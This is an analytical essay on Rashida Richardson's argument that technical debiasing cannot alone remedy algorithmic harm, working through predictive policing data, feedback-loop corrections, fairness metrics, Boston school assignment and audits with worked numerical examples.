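# Rashida Richardson's critique of technical debiasing as a remedy for algorithmic harm

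## What technical debiasing is, and what Richardson says against it

Public agencies in the United States use algorithms to help decide where police patrol and which school a child attends, and to assess defendants' risk for judges. Some of these systems produce worse results for Black and Latino people than for white people. One response is technical debiasing, which means changing an algorithm's data, training or outputs to reduce unequal results between groups, without changing the institution that uses it. Rashida Richardson, an American civil rights lawyer and technology policy scholar, argues that such changes cannot fix the problem alone. She says the bias starts in social, historical and institutional practices, which continue whatever engineers do to the software.

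Richardson earned a law degree at Northeastern University in Boston in 2011. She worked on HIV law and then, for the New York arm of the American Civil Liberties Union, on surveillance, fair housing and criminal justice. From 2018 to 2020 she directed policy research at the AI Now Institute, a center at New York University that studies the social effects of AI, where she co-wrote a 2019 study of police data. She joined the White House science office in July 2021 as senior policy advisor for data and democracy. In February 2022 she moved to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, as attorney advisor to its chair, Lina Khan. According to her curriculum vitae, she became senior counsel for artificial intelligence at Mastercard in April 2023, and TechCrunch's *Women in AI* (2024) lists the same post. Her position at Northeastern, whose faculty she joined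 in 2021, is less clear. Two undated profiles, both titled *Rashida Richardson*, agree that she works at Mastercard but differ on her Northeastern role. Foxglove, a British technology-justice group, describes her as on leave from an assistant professorship. The Institute for Experiential AI, a Northeastern center, lists her as its senior AI policy expert, an assistant professor of political science and an adjunct professor of law, under a heading that calls her a part-time lecturer.

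### The remedies she criticizes

Debiasing can begin with the data. An engineer removes records that look tainted, or reweights the data, counting some records more heavily in training so that an under-recorded group carries its proper weight. PredPol, a company that sold software to forecast where crime will occur, left drug offenses and traffic citations out of its inputs, reasoning that these depend heavily on an officer's discretion. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) respond that discretion enters much earlier and more widely, because officers also decide which events to investigate and which of those to record as crimes.

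Developers can also leave the data alone and adjust the system until its results or errors are equal or nearly equal across groups. The measure they use to compare groups, such as the share of each group wrongly flagged, is called a fairness metric. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score that some American courts use, defended its product in 2016 with a metric called predictive parity. Among defendants whom COMPAS scored as high-risk, similar shares of Black and white people went on to reoffend.

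An algorithmic audit is a structured check of a system's data, outputs or effects, by its owner or an outsider. In 2013 a federal court found that the sheriff's office of Maricopa County, Arizona, had stopped and detained Latino drivers unconstitutionally, and a judge ordered yearly reviews of the office's practices and data. Researchers at Arizona State University reviewed the data for 2014 to 2017 and found that the office was still making racially biased stops and arrests while under the court's order. In 2016 the court held several officers in contempt. These reviews involved no algorithm, but they show how an audit can find bias while leaving it to others, here the sheriff's office and the judge, to end it.

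### An example with two groups

A hypothetical example illustrates Richardson's objection. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, each with 30 offenders. Police record 24 of the offenders in the first group and 12 in the second, perhaps because they patrol the first group's streets more. For simplicity, assume they never record an innocent person.

A company now trains a tool on these records, and the tool reproduces them exactly, flagging the 24 people in the first group and the 12 in the second. Anyone who checks it against the records will find no errors for either group, and so no gap in errors between them. Measured against actual offending, the tool misses 6 of 30 offenders in the first group (20%) and 18 of 30 in the second (60%). An inspector might notice that it flags the first group twice as often, but couldn't determine from the records alone whether that gap comes from offending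 or from policing.

So the company makes the tool flag 18 people in each group. In the first group, the tool drops six people and now misses 12 of 30 offenders, or 40%. In the second, it has to add six from the 88 people with no record. Those 88 include 18 offenders whom police never recorded, but the tool can't tell which they are. Six random picks from the 88 will catch 1.2 offenders on average and flag 4.8 innocent people.

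| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Actual offenders | 30 | 30 |
| Offenders in police records | 24 | 12 |
| Missed when the tool copies the records | 6 (20%) | 18 (60%) |
| Missed under equal flagging, extra picks random | 12 (40%) | about 17 (56%) |
| Missed under equal flagging, all extra picks correct | 12 (40%) | 12 (40%) |

Equal flagging gives both groups the same burden of police attention, which may be a real gain for the first group if a flag leads to searches or surveillance. But the miss rates become equal only in the last row of the table, where the company has information from a source other than the police. Police still record 80% of offenders in one group and 40% in the other. Unless they change how they work, next year's records will again show 24 and 12 offenders, and the company will have to force equal flagging again. The corrected tool also looks worse than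 the original when judged against police records, which may be the only measure a buyer has. By that measure, it misses six recorded offenders in the first group and raises six apparent false alarms in the second.

The example understates how bad police records can be. Richardson and her co-authors define dirty data as records produced or shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices, including arrests of innocent people on whom officers planted evidence. The example also favors Richardson's argument by assuming 30 offenders on each side. In *Racial Segregation and The Data-Driven Society*, Richardson (2022) accepts that research has linked concentrated disadvantage to higher crime rates, though scholars dispute the cause. If the true numbers were 30 and 20, equal flagging would be the wrong goal, and no one could tell that from the police records either.

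### Her argument, step by step

Richardson nowhere sets her case out as a formal argument, but the study and the essay together support this reconstruction:

1. Data record what an institution does, and only through that what happens in the world.
2. What the institution does has structural causes, chiefly racial segregation.
3. Technical remedies act on the data or the model, and leave those causes in place.
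4. So remedies must also be legal, political and structural.

Richardson and colleagues start from the premise that police data reflect a department's "practices, policies, biases, and political and financial accounting needs". Hardly anyone would dispute this in general terms, and they give a clear example. Between 2005 and 2012, the Los Angeles police misrecorded some 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses. The error came to light only in 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol, though no evidence shows whether the faulty entries went into the software. People disagree about how extensive such distortion is and whether anyone can measure it.

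Richardson uses the premise about segregation to argue that better police record-keeping would not be enough. She describes how housing agencies, local governments and white residents' groups concentrated poverty and other social problems in nonwhite neighborhoods, first through explicitly racial laws and later through zoning, school funding and private choice. Police treat these neighborhoods as places of disorder and patrol them more heavily, which produces more records, so even a department whose officers honestly recorded every stop would have lopsided data.

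Richardson also makes a second, less familiar argument about segregation. White Americans dominate the technology sector, and many of them have lived at a distance from the conditions their systems deal with. In her view, this affects problem formulation, the choice of what a system should predict or optimize, which is made before anyone builds a model. She argues that it also limits what developers recognize as a remedy, so a technical fix seems like the natural answer. Her evidence is thinner for this argument, since she relies on figures about who works in the field, sociological theory and one worked case, a school-assignment algorithm in Boston. She does not draw on studies that compare how developers from different backgrounds think.

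The third premise isn't quite true by definition. Technical debiasing means leaving the institution as it is, but a tool's outputs affect the institution that uses it. If patrols follow the flags in the two-group example, equal flagging will send more officers to the second group and fewer to the first, and the recording rates of 80% and 40% may well move closer together. A change to the model would then have changed police practice. But it would not have changed the reasons the neighborhoods differ, which is where Richardson places the root cause, her term for the social or institutional practice that produces an inequality which an algorithm then repeats.

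Richardson's conclusion also depends on the premise that a proper remedy has to address the cause of the harm. Much of her disagreement with people who work on fairness metrics is probably about this premise. A bank that equalizes its loan approvals helps the borrowers it used to turn away, even while the wealth gap behind their applications persists. Someone who counts that as a remedy can accept everything Richardson says about data and segregation and still draw a milder conclusion. Richardson favors transformative justice, which responds to a harm by changing the social conditions that produced it. She expects this approach to yield "technical and non-technical interventions", so she does not reject technical work.

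### Three claims of different strength

A critic of debiasing might claim that technical remedies are insufficient alone, that they cannot work at all in some settings, or that they do harm by making a bad system look legitimate. Each claim needs its own evidence, and Richardson does not commit herself equally to all three in her texts.

Richardson argues that technical remedies are insufficient alone. She writes that primarily technical solutions such as audits "cannot meaningfully redress problems that stem from structural inequality", and that as long as people treat algorithmic bias as a technical issue, their solutions "will always fall short". Many people in the field agree. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness in machine learning, illustrates the point with a study of Uber drivers, written partly by people who worked for the company. Women earned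 7% less per active hour than men, although the algorithm that matched drivers with riders ignored gender. The gap came from where women drove, how long they had been on the platform and how fast they drove. An engineer looking for a gender bias to remove from the matching algorithm would have found none. An audit that varied only the drivers' names could have tested whether riders cancel on women, but would have missed the other ways gender affects pay. The textbook's suggestions include easier reporting of harassment, warnings to drivers who speed and safer neighborhoods. Uber could build the first two into its app, so a remedy can be software without being a debiasing technique. The researchers who conducted the study did not regard the gap as discrimination at all.

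In the 2019 study, Richardson and her co-authors rule out technical remedies entirely for only one problem, crimes and offenders that never entered the record, such as the 18 unrecorded offenders in the example. They say there is no technical "fix" for these omissions and know of no documented way to adjust for what police did not write down, although a vendor can delete tainted entries. They are more guarded about tainted entries that do exist, calling the separation of good data from bad "extremely difficult, if not impossible". They also write that where police misconduct is proven, nobody can rely on a predictive system "without extensive independent auditing or other accountability measures", which leaves room for a system that has passed such an audit.

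P. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist and co-founder of PredPol whom they quote, drew the opposite lesson in 2018, arguing that researchers should work hard to detect and correct the biases in police data instead of rejecting the data out of hand. His proposal has some support, because victim surveys can measure part of what police records leave out. From such surveys, the US Department of Justice estimates that fewer than half of violent crimes are reported to the police. A survey like this might help correct the totals for a city or a large district, but the company could not use it to decide which of the 88 people to flag. The impossibility claim therefore looks stronger for software that predicts who will be involved in a crime than for software that predicts where crime will happen.

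Richardson says that crime-mapping tools "mask or legitimize disproportionate policing", and that favorable evaluations of them obscure the part police play in keeping segregation going. These statements are about the tools and their reception, and she doesn't go as far as saying that attempts to debias the tools do harm by lending legitimacy. She comes nearest in the 2019 study, where she and her co-authors describe PredPol's emphasis on crime reports, which the company called victim data, as an attempt to present those data as objective and untainted. One could plausibly infer from this that a cleaned dataset or a passed audit helps a police department deflect criticism. Supporting that inference would take a case in which a city bought a tool, or kept one it would otherwise have dropped, because someone had certified it as fair.

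## Whether biased police data can be cleaned

To show why police data are hard to clean, Richardson and colleagues studied departments where investigators or courts had already documented misconduct, so the researchers did not have to prove it themselves.

### Thirteen jurisdictions

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Richardson and her co-authors looked for places where police had developed or used such software around the time of an official investigation, court order or settlement over unlawful or biased policing. They found thirteen and compared the dates of the misconduct with the years of data the software could have drawn on. In nine jurisdictions, data from the period of misconduct was available to the system, while the evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

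The availability of dirty data to a department's software does not prove that the software used it. Richardson and her co-authors write that secrecy often makes it hard to "draw a straight line" from one to the other. Some coverage missed this distinction. Chappell, in *NYU Study Shows ‘Predictive Policing Systems’ Promote Bad Data, Bad Policing*, wrote that predictive policing was spreading bad police work in at least 13 cities. The count of nine is also a little uncertain, because Richardson and her co-authors mark the evidence as unclear for four places in their appendix (Baltimore, Ferguson, Milwaukee and Maricopa County) but present Maricopa as one of the nine in the main text.

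Chicago is the strongest case. From 2012, its police used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of becoming a victim or an offender in a shooting or homicide. The inputs included how often a person had been shot or assaulted, age at the latest arrest, gang affiliation, and earlier arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics. Most of these inputs came from arrests, not convictions. Federal investigators reviewed the department's records for 2011 to 2016 and found that officers had used unconstitutional force and that video contradicted officers' written reports. Some of those false reports had led to false arrests and convictions.

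The list became public in 2017 after a freedom-of-information lawsuit and covered 398,684 people. Of all Black men under 30 in Chicago, 56% had a score. More than a third of the people listed had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, and almost 70% of that group had a high risk score. It is unclear how the tool scored people who had no arrest, since age at the latest arrest was one of the inputs, and Richardson and colleagues do not explain this. The case also cannot establish how much of the racial pattern came from bad records, because the list counted how often someone had been shot, which officers cannot easily invent, and Richardson and colleagues did not recalculate the scores without the suspect arrests.

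Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated an early version of the list in 2016. As Richardson and colleagues report it, the list did not reduce gun violence or anyone's chance of becoming a victim. People on it were 50% more likely than similar people off it to have at least one contact card, the form that officers fill out after a street stop. The article describes a direct effect on arrests from being on the list, but none from the extra police contacts. Police may have used the list to choose whom to arrest. In 2016 they arrested 280 people with scores in four gang raids over six months, while only 26 people came to a "call-in" under a program that was supposed to offer social services. Because arrests counted toward the score, an arrest prompted by the list could raise that person's next score.

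The link between biased policing and the system's output is weaker in New Orleans. Federal investigators found unlawful stops, searches and arrests there between 2005 and 2011. In 2012 the city began using software from the data-mining company Palantir, which drew on police reports, calls for service and cards describing street encounters. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned these records. City officials described the people the system identified as overwhelmingly young, Black and male. Police had targeted the same group, though Richardson and colleagues accept that the overlap could have other explanations.

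A court found that the Maricopa County sheriff's office was targeting Latino drivers. The office had no known predictive system of its own, but the city of Mesa, which shared data with it, bought PredPol in 2016. Nobody has confirmed that the sheriff's records reached PredPol, and "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" reports "no current evidence of dirty data" in the county's systems.

### What remains after the bad records go

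PredPol left out the offenses it thought most open to officers' discretion. HunchLab, a rival product from the Philadelphia company Azavea, instead relied on calls from the public for minor public-order offenses. Its makers said such calls had no enforcement bias. Richardson and colleagues answer that callers have prejudices too. They cite the white woman who called the police in 2018 about a Black family having a barbecue at a lake in Oakland. They also cite a study of 311, New York's line for non-emergency complaints. In poorer communities of color with the largest influx of white residents, complaints rose much faster than elsewhere and were three times as likely to end in a summons or arrest. Police also decide how to respond to a call and whether to arrest anyone.

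This objection probably matters more for noise and loitering than for burglary. A prejudiced caller can report an ordinary barbecue as suspicious, but people usually report a burglary only when one has happened. Richardson and her coauthors note that in 2018 the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, treated racial bias in calls for service as an open question.

Records of serious crime have a different weakness because police may want fewer of them. In New York, some precinct commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, while other officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. Anyone cleaning that department's data would need to know which serious crimes to add and which minor ones to remove.

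A vendor would also need the police to identify tainted records, which departments have little incentive to do. Nobody has a method for spotting such records as they come in. And some biased records contain no errors. New Orleans police, for example, enforced an old "crimes against nature" statute against transgender residents, and people convicted under it made up about 40% of the local sex offender registry. Some officers fabricated evidence, but a true record of a conviction under that statute would pass any check for accuracy.

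A cruder option is to throw out every record from the years of proven misconduct. This is feasible but assumes the later years are better. Philadelphia settled a lawsuit over racially biased stops in 2011, and Richardson and her co-authors list another finding of biased practices there for the first half of 2017.

### A loop between two equal areas

Even accurate records can mislead if police collect them mostly in areas they chose to patrol because of earlier records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as drawing colored balls from an urn. Each color stands for an area and each ball for a recorded crime. Police patrol the area whose color is drawn, and if they find a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

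Suppose two areas have equal crime, but one starts with 20 recorded crimes and the other with 10. If patrols are assigned in proportion to these records, the first area gets two-thirds of them. A patrol is equally likely to find crime in either area, so the first area also gets two-thirds of the new records on average. Its expected share of patrols therefore stays at two-thirds however long this continues, and the department never learns that the areas have equal crime. Individual runs vary by chance, but the first area ends up with less than half of the patrols in only about 3% of them.

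When two areas have equal crime rates, the loop preserves an old skew but does not, on average, increase it. The skew keeps growing if the rates differ even slightly. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second.

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the new records. The system ignores a larger share of the crimes police find in areas they visit more often. With two areas, it keeps a record from one area with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. The table follows the example for 90 days, assuming that half of all patrols find a crime and that the department updates its plan only at the end.

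| | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 20 | 10 |
| Patrols in 90 days | 60 | 30 |
| Crimes found | 30 | 15 |
| Total records if the system keeps everything | 50 | 25 |
| New records kept under the correction | 10 (a third) | 10 (two-thirds) |
| Total records under the correction | 30 | 20 |

Without the correction, the first area still has two-thirds of the records. With it, the share falls to 60%, then to about 57% after another 90 days, and it keeps moving toward one-half as both areas add equal numbers of new records to the original 20 and 10. The correction only filters the input, so the software does not have to change. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to a simulation of PredPol in Oakland, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct split between areas.

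The correction relies on officers recording crime at its true rate wherever they go. Suppose instead that, because of arrest quotas or planted evidence, officers in the first area log twice as many incidents per visit as they would in the second. The corrected system again ends up sending two-thirds of patrols to the first area. That is still better than the uncorrected system, which would eventually send every patrol there. But the filter only adjusts for how often police visit a place, not for what they do there. It also cannot restore crimes that nobody recorded. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail once recorded crime no longer tracks true crime, which is the situation that Richardson and her co-authors describe.

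### The modelers' case

Brantingham, the PredPol co-founder who favors correcting police data, has tried to measure how much bias it takes to affect a predictive model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his simulations. He removed between 2% and 20% of crimes from a real dataset to simulate officers downgrading them, and in other runs added crimes in the same proportions. Removing crimes changed the model's parameters noticeably only when the bias was substantial, while adding them did so at 10%. This suggests that some sloppy recording need not ruin a forecast, but it is less reassuring about places where most crimes never reach the police.

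Modelers also object that critics have simulated the wrong data. The best-known simulation, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac published in 2016 and HRDAG summarizes in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), used drug crimes in Oakland, but PredPol excludes drug crimes. Patrols are also meant to deter crime, not to produce arrests. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) cite an experiment in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to four arrests. If patrols add so few arrests to the data, arrests will hardly sustain a feedback loop, though stops still could.

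The modelers' best field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where Mohler, Short and colleagues tested their algorithm in three police divisions (*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, 2015). On some days the algorithm chose the 20 areas to patrol, and on other days human analysts chose them. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two kinds of day (*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, 2018). There were more arrests in the areas the algorithm picked, but arrests were lower or comparable after adjusting for those areas' crime rates. Several of the researchers who ran the 2015 trial had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

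The trial is good evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more racially skewed than analysts did. It is weak evidence about dirty data, because the analysts worked in the same department and used its records. If those records overstated crime in Latino neighborhoods, both methods could have sent patrols there and the comparison would still have shown no difference. The researchers also did not test what happens after years of patrols have fed back into the data.

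### Training on victims' reports

Akpinar and colleagues tested the data that modelers prefer by simulating a system that learns only from crimes that victims report. They generated artificial crimes for the 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia, using a 2014 survey that asked residents whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Between 13% and 33% of victims had told the police, depending on the district. The researchers trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes and had it choose 50 one-kilometer squares a day as hot spots. They knew where the true hot spots were because they had generated the crimes themselves.

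In Usaquén, which had the highest victimization rate and the lowest reporting rate, the model predicted about 20% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, it predicted 126% of the true number. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. The data came from neither arrests nor patrols, so leaving out officers' discretion had not made it clean.

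The researchers then tried to correct for unreported crime by dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often placed them in the wrong squares within the district, because a district-wide rate doesn't indicate where the unreported crimes took place. Fixing that would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. A city could therefore use a victim survey to decide how many patrols a district should get, but not which streets they should cover.

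These results support Richardson's doubts about cleaning the data, but they don't show that victims' reports always exaggerate crime in Black neighborhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. This difference could send more patrols to Black neighborhoods even if every report were true. Distrust of the police has the opposite effect. In Maricopa County, federal investigators described a "wall of distrust" that discouraged people from reporting crime, so Latino areas there may have looked safer than they were. Richardson and her co-authors accept that missing reports can lead to under-policing, but consider over-policing the more serious civil rights problem.

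*Segregation and Place-Based Predictive Policing*, a later presentation by Richardson on the National Academies' website, describes where one algorithm predicted crime. Neighborhoods with the smallest share of white residents had the most predictions, and the number rose with the share of Black and Latino residents and with concentrations of poorer households or public housing. Richardson traces this pattern to segregation. Whatever its cause, the pattern matters because it shows who would bear the extra policing. But her list of findings doesn't compare the predictions with any measure of crime from outside the police, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from skewed records and how much from real differences in crime.

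### Recent tests

Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's published method with ordinary hot-spot mapping, using crime records from Baltimore, one of the thirteen jurisdictions in the 2019 study. They simulated 300 days of patrols in eight scenarios. PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of them and had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and white neighborhoods in five. Both approaches produced feedback loops, and in some scenarios these sent extra patrols to white neighborhoods. The researchers warn that PredPol could do worse over a longer period because its bias grew faster.

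This is useful to a city choosing between the two methods, since rejecting the software would not have removed the loop. But the simulation treats Baltimore's police records as the true crimes and gives every crime a 40% chance of being reported, wherever it happens. It therefore leaves out both the dirty data that worried Richardson and the uneven reporting that distorted the forecasts for Bogotá.

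Other researchers have tried to find or correct the distortions. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) builds under-reporting into the forecast, but does not distinguish crimes that victims did not report from crimes that police declined to record, because local police forces almost never supply the information needed to tell them apart. Reporting rates also depend on how the police behave. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research showing that people report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate, so a correction based on last year's survey may be wrong after a police scandal.

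*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) has the more modest aim of flagging areas whose reporting looks unusual compared with areas that have similar crime records. The researchers say this does not amount to estimating missing crime. The method could also miss the kind of bias that most concerns Richardson, because if police over-patrol a whole set of similar neighborhoods, each will look normal beside the others.

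Even a good correction may not help if the people using it don't accept it. In the preliminary draft *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (2026), González, De Martini and colleagues asked senior Colombian police officers which of two fictional neighborhoods had more crime, giving them the number of crimes residents had reported and the share of crimes residents report. A neighborhood with 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate, for example, had 160 crimes, while one with 100 reports and a 50% rate had 200. Officers chose correctly 77% of the time when the neighborhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% when they had to adjust for reporting rates. Some received advice from an algorithm that made the adjustment. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), reports that this advice did not improve predictions on average, because the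 officers who most needed it tended to override it.

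## Whether fairness metrics and audits can reach the causes

Richardson does not think cleaner police records would be enough. In "Racial Segregation and the Data-Driven Society", she argues that segregation affects the data an algorithm learns from, the problem its developers set out to solve and the standards officials later use to judge it.

Richardson's account of the data mostly follows the 2019 study, but she also considers how policing affects housing. Heavy policing concentrates arrests and imprisonment in already poor neighborhoods, and she cites research suggesting that this lowers home values and speeds the departure of white residents. If so, patrols that follow skewed records also help keep the city segregated.

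Richardson's account of developers draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who argues that generations of living apart have shaped how white Americans see racial matters. She adds that white people come to see all-white neighborhoods as normal rather than as a product of segregation. A developer with that outlook may treat an unequal city as a given and design around it. *A broader view of discrimination* describes an experiment that found programmers' race and gender made no difference to whether they wrote biased code. But it was a lab study, and a more diverse team might matter earlier, by asking whether anyone should build the product at all, which is closer to Richardson's concern.

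### School assignment in Boston

Until 2014, Boston divided the city into three zones, let families choose mainly among the schools in their zone, and held a lottery when a school had too many applicants. Some children traveled as far as ten miles. The district wanted to offer "good schools, close to home", and in 2013 it adopted a plan designed by researchers at MIT. The district sorted its schools into four tiers by test results. The new algorithm gave each family a list with the two nearest schools in the top tier, the four nearest in the top two tiers and the six nearest in the top three, plus every school within a mile. Families ranked the schools they wanted, and a lottery still decided who got into schools with too many applicants.

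*An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy* (O'Brien, Hill and Contreras, 2018) covers the policy's first three years in kindergarten and sixth grade. The researchers concluded that no assignment system can provide good schools close to home when they are unevenly spread. The city's southern neighborhoods, where many Black and poor families live, had very few top-tier schools and more children competing for each seat. According to the Dorchester Reporter's *Report asserts that assignment system fails city's minority students*, families in Roxbury, Mattapan and Dorchester had a third as much practical access to top-tier schools as families in better-served areas.

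Suppose the north and south of a city have 100 children each, and there are 40 seats in good schools, 30 in the north and 10 in the south. If every child goes to school nearby, 30% of northern children and 10% of southern children get a good seat. A citywide lottery could give 20% of each group a good seat, but then at least ten southern children would have to travel north. An assignment rule can therefore offer equal access or short journeys, but not both, and it can't increase the number of good seats.

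This supports Richardson's main point, but the algorithm could still have been improved. The Boston plan counted schools without accounting for how many children were competing for them, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend an algorithm that does. They also found that the district had mistakenly built sixth graders' lists from schools with kindergartens and then deleted the ones without a sixth grade, so some families never saw the top-tier schools the policy had promised them. Black kindergartners were also less likely than white kindergartners to enter the lottery in its first round (64% versus 85%), when 26% of entrants got a top-tier school, compared with 14% in the second round. Earlier outreach might narrow that gap without a new algorithm or a new school.

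The plan's effects were mixed. The longest quarter of kindergarten journeys became half a mile shorter each way. The share of Black sixth graders who got their first choice rose 12 percentage points to 73%, while the share of white sixth graders who did rose 2 points to 86%. Removing distant schools from the lists may have raised these figures by itself. Kindergartens became slightly more segregated. The average Black or Latino kindergartner attended a school where the Black and Latino share was 7 points above the district's, compared with 5 points under the old zones. Most of the inequalities in access existed before the plan.

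Richardson blames how the problem was formulated, and in particular developers whose narrow understanding of segregation kept them from seeing that their approach was futile. Her evidence is a paper by Itai Ashlagi and Peng Shi, who warned that a lottery designed to keep neighbors together might increase segregation, because race and income correlate with geography. She objects that they showed little understanding of why this correlation exists. The paper is thin evidence of what the developers knew, and the district, not the developers, had made "close to home" a goal. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *Report on Boston school assignment plan is troubling*, both supporters and opponents of the reform were already saying in 2012 and 2013 that assignment could not fix school quality.

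So Boston seems to have adopted the plan knowing its main limitation, perhaps because shorter journeys were worthwhile and good schools take a long time to build. The case is therefore weaker evidence that developers with a different background would have produced a different result. It may better support structural remedies, since knowing the cause was not enough to get it fixed.

### Police technology in Chicago

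Richardson's argument about standards concerns crime-mapping software. Police usually map burglary, theft and vandalism and leave out fraud and corporate crime, which she says cost society more. She explains that these offenses are hard to tie to a place, but she also cites *White Collar Crime Risk Zones* (2017), a project that mapped financial crime. Police therefore leave them out partly by choice, and a city can call a mapping tool successful without asking what it does about most of the harm from crime.

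Her main case is a pilot that the Chicago police began in 2017 at a cost of $18 million. It combined street cameras, HunchLab's forecasts and ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire. The pilot started in six districts with high gun violence and later covered twelve. From January through July, shootings in the 7th District, which includes Englewood, fell 39% from a year earlier, and murders fell 33%, to 34. Officials credited the technology, although murders across the city rose 3%, to 402.

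Richardson replies that the officials ignored segregation. Englewood is 94% Black, and 44% of its residents are poor, compared with 20% of all Chicagoans. She links conditions in the pilot neighborhoods to an expressway, the demolition of public housing and school closures. She also suggests that some of the violence may have moved to other areas, but concedes that this is "merely conjecture".

Murders in the 7th District fell by about 17, from 51 to 34, while murders in the rest of the city rose by about 28, from 340 to 368. Even if every murder Englewood avoided had happened elsewhere, 11 of the additional murders would need another explanation. One of Richardson's footnotes also quotes a University of Chicago research center's figure that shootings citywide fell 22% in 2017. Some violence may still have moved between districts, but displacement is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

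The citywide fall also weakens the police's case, because it suggests that shootings in Englewood would have declined somewhat without the pilot. The police had picked districts with unusually high violence, and such places often improve after a bad year whatever anyone does. Richardson calls the claims of success "specious and erroneous", but on this evidence they are closer to unproven. Her best counter-evidence is a 2021 study by Mitchell Doucette and colleagues, which she cites in another footnote. They compared large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found that ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests, though county totals could hide an effect in a single district.

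Richardson compares the pilot's results with an estimate that reducing segregation between Black and white residents could cut Chicago's homicide rate by 30%. The estimate comes from *The Cost of Segregation* (2017), an Urban Institute report that found more homicide in more segregated American metropolitan areas. The 30% is a projection from that association, and it assumes that a less segregated Chicago would come to resemble places that are less segregated now, which may differ from it in many other ways. If the estimate were right, there would be about 120 fewer murders citywide over the same seven months, seven times the fall in Englewood. But desegregation takes decades, while a city can install gunshot detectors within a year, and Richardson names no program that would achieve desegregation.

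More practically, she argues that officials should have compared the pilot with other uses of the money. In an earlier interview, *Alarming Bias in Predictive Policing* (Richardson, 2019), she urged local leaders to ask residents what social support a limited budget could provide. That test is hard to object to, though she doesn't apply it to the $18 million either.

### Her two statements about audits

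In 2019 Richardson did not rule out independently audited systems, but in the later essay she denies that audits can meaningfully redress structural inequality. The two positions are compatible because an audit might show that a forecast matches actual crime, but it would not address the reasons crime is higher in some neighborhoods.

Another passage in the essay is harder to reconcile with the 2019 study. Some scholars and vendors consider crime-mapping tools acceptable with reasonable safeguards, and Richardson answers that this position requires ignoring segregation completely. An independent audit is a safeguard, so she seems to be rejecting a view she had earlier left open. Yet in her later presentation on the National Academies' website, she proposes that the Justice Department keep an inventory of police technology vendors and evaluations of their systems. She evidently still wants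 someone to check the tools, but her expectations of those checks have changed.

How much an audit can achieve depends on what the auditor is allowed to question. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* points out that an auditor who starts after an institution has chosen its objective may end up certifying an unequal policy. In Boston, someone who checked only whether the software followed its rules could have caught the sixth-grade mistake and missed the uneven spread of schools. O'Brien and colleagues looked at the whole system and told the district that the better solution was more good schools in more places. Their evaluation was an audit in the broad sense, and Richardson relies on it for her strongest example. It identified the cause, but only the city could act on it.

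Other critics doubt that institutions will act. The AI Now Institute, where Richardson used to work, warns that audits can entrench the power of technology companies, draw attention away from structural responses and leave the work of accountability to those with the fewest resources. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 post in ICLR Blogposts, goes further and argues that current fairness audits mainly serve to legitimize the systems under review. These risks are plausible, but the Boston evaluators publicly reported that the plan had missed its main goals, which is unlikely to have legitimized it.

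### What a fairness metric can show

Arithmetic shows a limit of fairness metrics. In a hypothetical example, a score predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in one group and 20 in the other later reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Reoffenders the score catches | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
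| Others wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The score has predictive parity, the metric that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, and it flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups. But non-reoffenders in Group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. In each group, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c, where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders who are flagged. If v and c are the same in both groups but p differs, the shares of non-reoffenders flagged must differ too, unless everyone flagged reoffends or no reoffenders are flagged.

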